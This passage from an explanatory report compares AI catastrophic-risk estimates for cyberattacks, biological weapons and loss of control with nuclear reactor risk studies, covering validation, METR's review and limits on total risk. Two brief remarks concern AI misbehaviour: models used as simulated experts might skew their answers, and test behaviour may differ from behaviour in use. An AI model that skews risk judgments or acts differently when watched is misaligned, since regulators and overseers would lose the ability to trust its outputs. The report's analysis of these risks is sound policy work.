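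Suppose a method reports "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 80 per cent of the time when the risk is high. Someone who starts with even odds and then reads a report of "low" should be only about 54 per cent confident that the risk is low.

METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic, that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, will also no longer apply once a stronger model arrives. The Surry reactor, by contrast, was much the same in 1978 as in 1975. The Lewis group reported to a regulator, which could decide how its staff used the study, while METR's review has no such authority behind it.

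### The dispute over validation

Insurers can check a forecast of flood damage against later floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check estimates of catastrophic AI risk this way, because the catastrophes have not happened and near misses have rarely been documented. Waiting for enough disasters to check the estimates would defeat their purpose. The workshop did not settle what evidence should suffice in the meantime.

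SaferAI answers that numerical estimates can at least be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cybercrime by ten, and the damage hardly changes, the model needs fixing. This check works for large effects, but the $68 billion estimate for Mythos Preview would be much harder to test, because it is only about 14 per cent of an estimated yearly total that could be anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion.

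The workshop's participants suggested more modest checks. Analysts can vary each input to see which ones change the estimate, or ask different experts and see whether the same factors come out as most important. These checks can expose a fragile estimate, but a consistent risk model can still be wrong. Trials like the one by Hong and colleagues test single factors better, and Jackson and colleagues consider such trials underused.

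Participants were divided over using AI models to simulate experts. Simulated experts are cheap and always available, while human specialists who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are very scarce. But using AI models to judge the danger of AI models is circular, and a more capable model might have an incentive to skew its answers. Many participants also doubted that more detailed risk models would help. When the data are poor, extra detail gives a false sense of accuracy.

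Using several risk models together drew more agreement. If two models give different figures for the total harm but both rank one safeguard above another, that ranking may be reliable enough to act on. This is persuasive only if the models are independent, and at present they draw heavily on each other. For example, Anterola and colleagues took their stage-by-stage illustration of a network attack from SaferAI's ransomware estimates, although they kept those figures out of their dollar total. They also noticed a mismatch between the views of SaferAI's experts, who expected AI to help most with getting into a network and running malicious software there, and the simulated attacks, in which AI models had the most trouble moving through the network and getting data out.

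### AI estimates and the conditions that reactors met

AI estimates so far meet few of the conditions that made some reactor estimates credible:

| Condition | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of scenarios | Good catalogues of methods, partial coverage | Stages known, routes through them disputed | No past cases to build on |
| Records of single steps | Simulated attacks and breach reports | A few trials, little on the later stages | Behaviour in tests, which may differ from behaviour in use |
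| Near misses | Many incidents, but AI's part often goes unrecorded | Almost none | Largely in companies' private records |
| Shared causes | Mostly ignored | Partly considered | Poorly understood |
| Stability | Attackers, defences and models all change | Models change faster than laboratory work | Each new model may behave differently |
| Outside review | Some, with no agreed standard | Some, with no agreed standard | METR's review, with no agreed standard |
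| Public limit on probability | None | None | None |

Cyber risk comes closest to meeting these conditions. Its record is better than the nuclear one in one respect, because successful attacks are common and core meltdowns are very rare. The FBI received about 860,000 complaints of internet crime in 2024. But attackers seldom publish their failures, so analysts know less about the chance of success at each stage than about completed attacks. Reactor analysts had almost no records of meltdowns, but they had good records of how parts such as pumps performed.

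Instability is the hardest condition to fix. Reactor engineers could use decades of records, but an AI benchmark can stop being informative within a year, and a trial of one model may provide little evidence about its successor. More data will help only if researchers collect it faster than the models change.

The estimates are not equally weak for every purpose, as was also true of WASH-1400:

| Use | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
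|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking weaknesses | Yes, with caution | Mainly to decide what to measure next | Mainly to decide what to investigate |
| Comparing before and after | Yes, if someone measures the safeguards | For single tasks that a trial can cover | For single safeguards under test conditions |
| Meeting a limit on total risk | Only if the total is far from the limit | No | No |

Ranking is the most promising use of risk estimates, as it was for reactors in 1975. If a company learns from a risk model that its customer identity checks matter more than another filter, it can test those checks directly. The mismatch over network attacks is a reason not to trust the ranking too much. In biology, the attempt at an estimate failed but still showed that researchers should study the practical stages, where an improvement would raise the danger most.

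Comparing the cyber risk of two ways of releasing the same model could soon become practical, because many of the doubtful inputs cancel out. That leaves the effect of the safeguards, which companies could measure. But attackers, unlike pumps in a nuclear plant, can respond by changing their methods, and if they do, the inputs no longer cancel out.

A limit on total risk is not workable for biological weapons and loss of control, because experts could produce almost any total and nobody could correct it. For cyber risk, an estimate can support a decision if it is many times above or below the limit and the analyst has tested several pessimistic or optimistic assumptions together. In most decisions about vetted access, the estimate is closer to the limit than that. Anterola and colleagues found that their result for such access changes with the inputs, and that near the top of their range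 it comes within a factor of two of the benchmark.

Even with better estimates, AI regulators would still have to decide where to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues found that the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. AI regulators would also have to decide what to measure an increase against. If each new model is allowed to raise the chance of an attack by up to one percentage point over the models already available, ten successive models could raise it by ten points without any company exceeding its limit. The NRC anticipated this problem with small changes to reactors, and in its guide it instructs reviewers to consider their cumulative effect.
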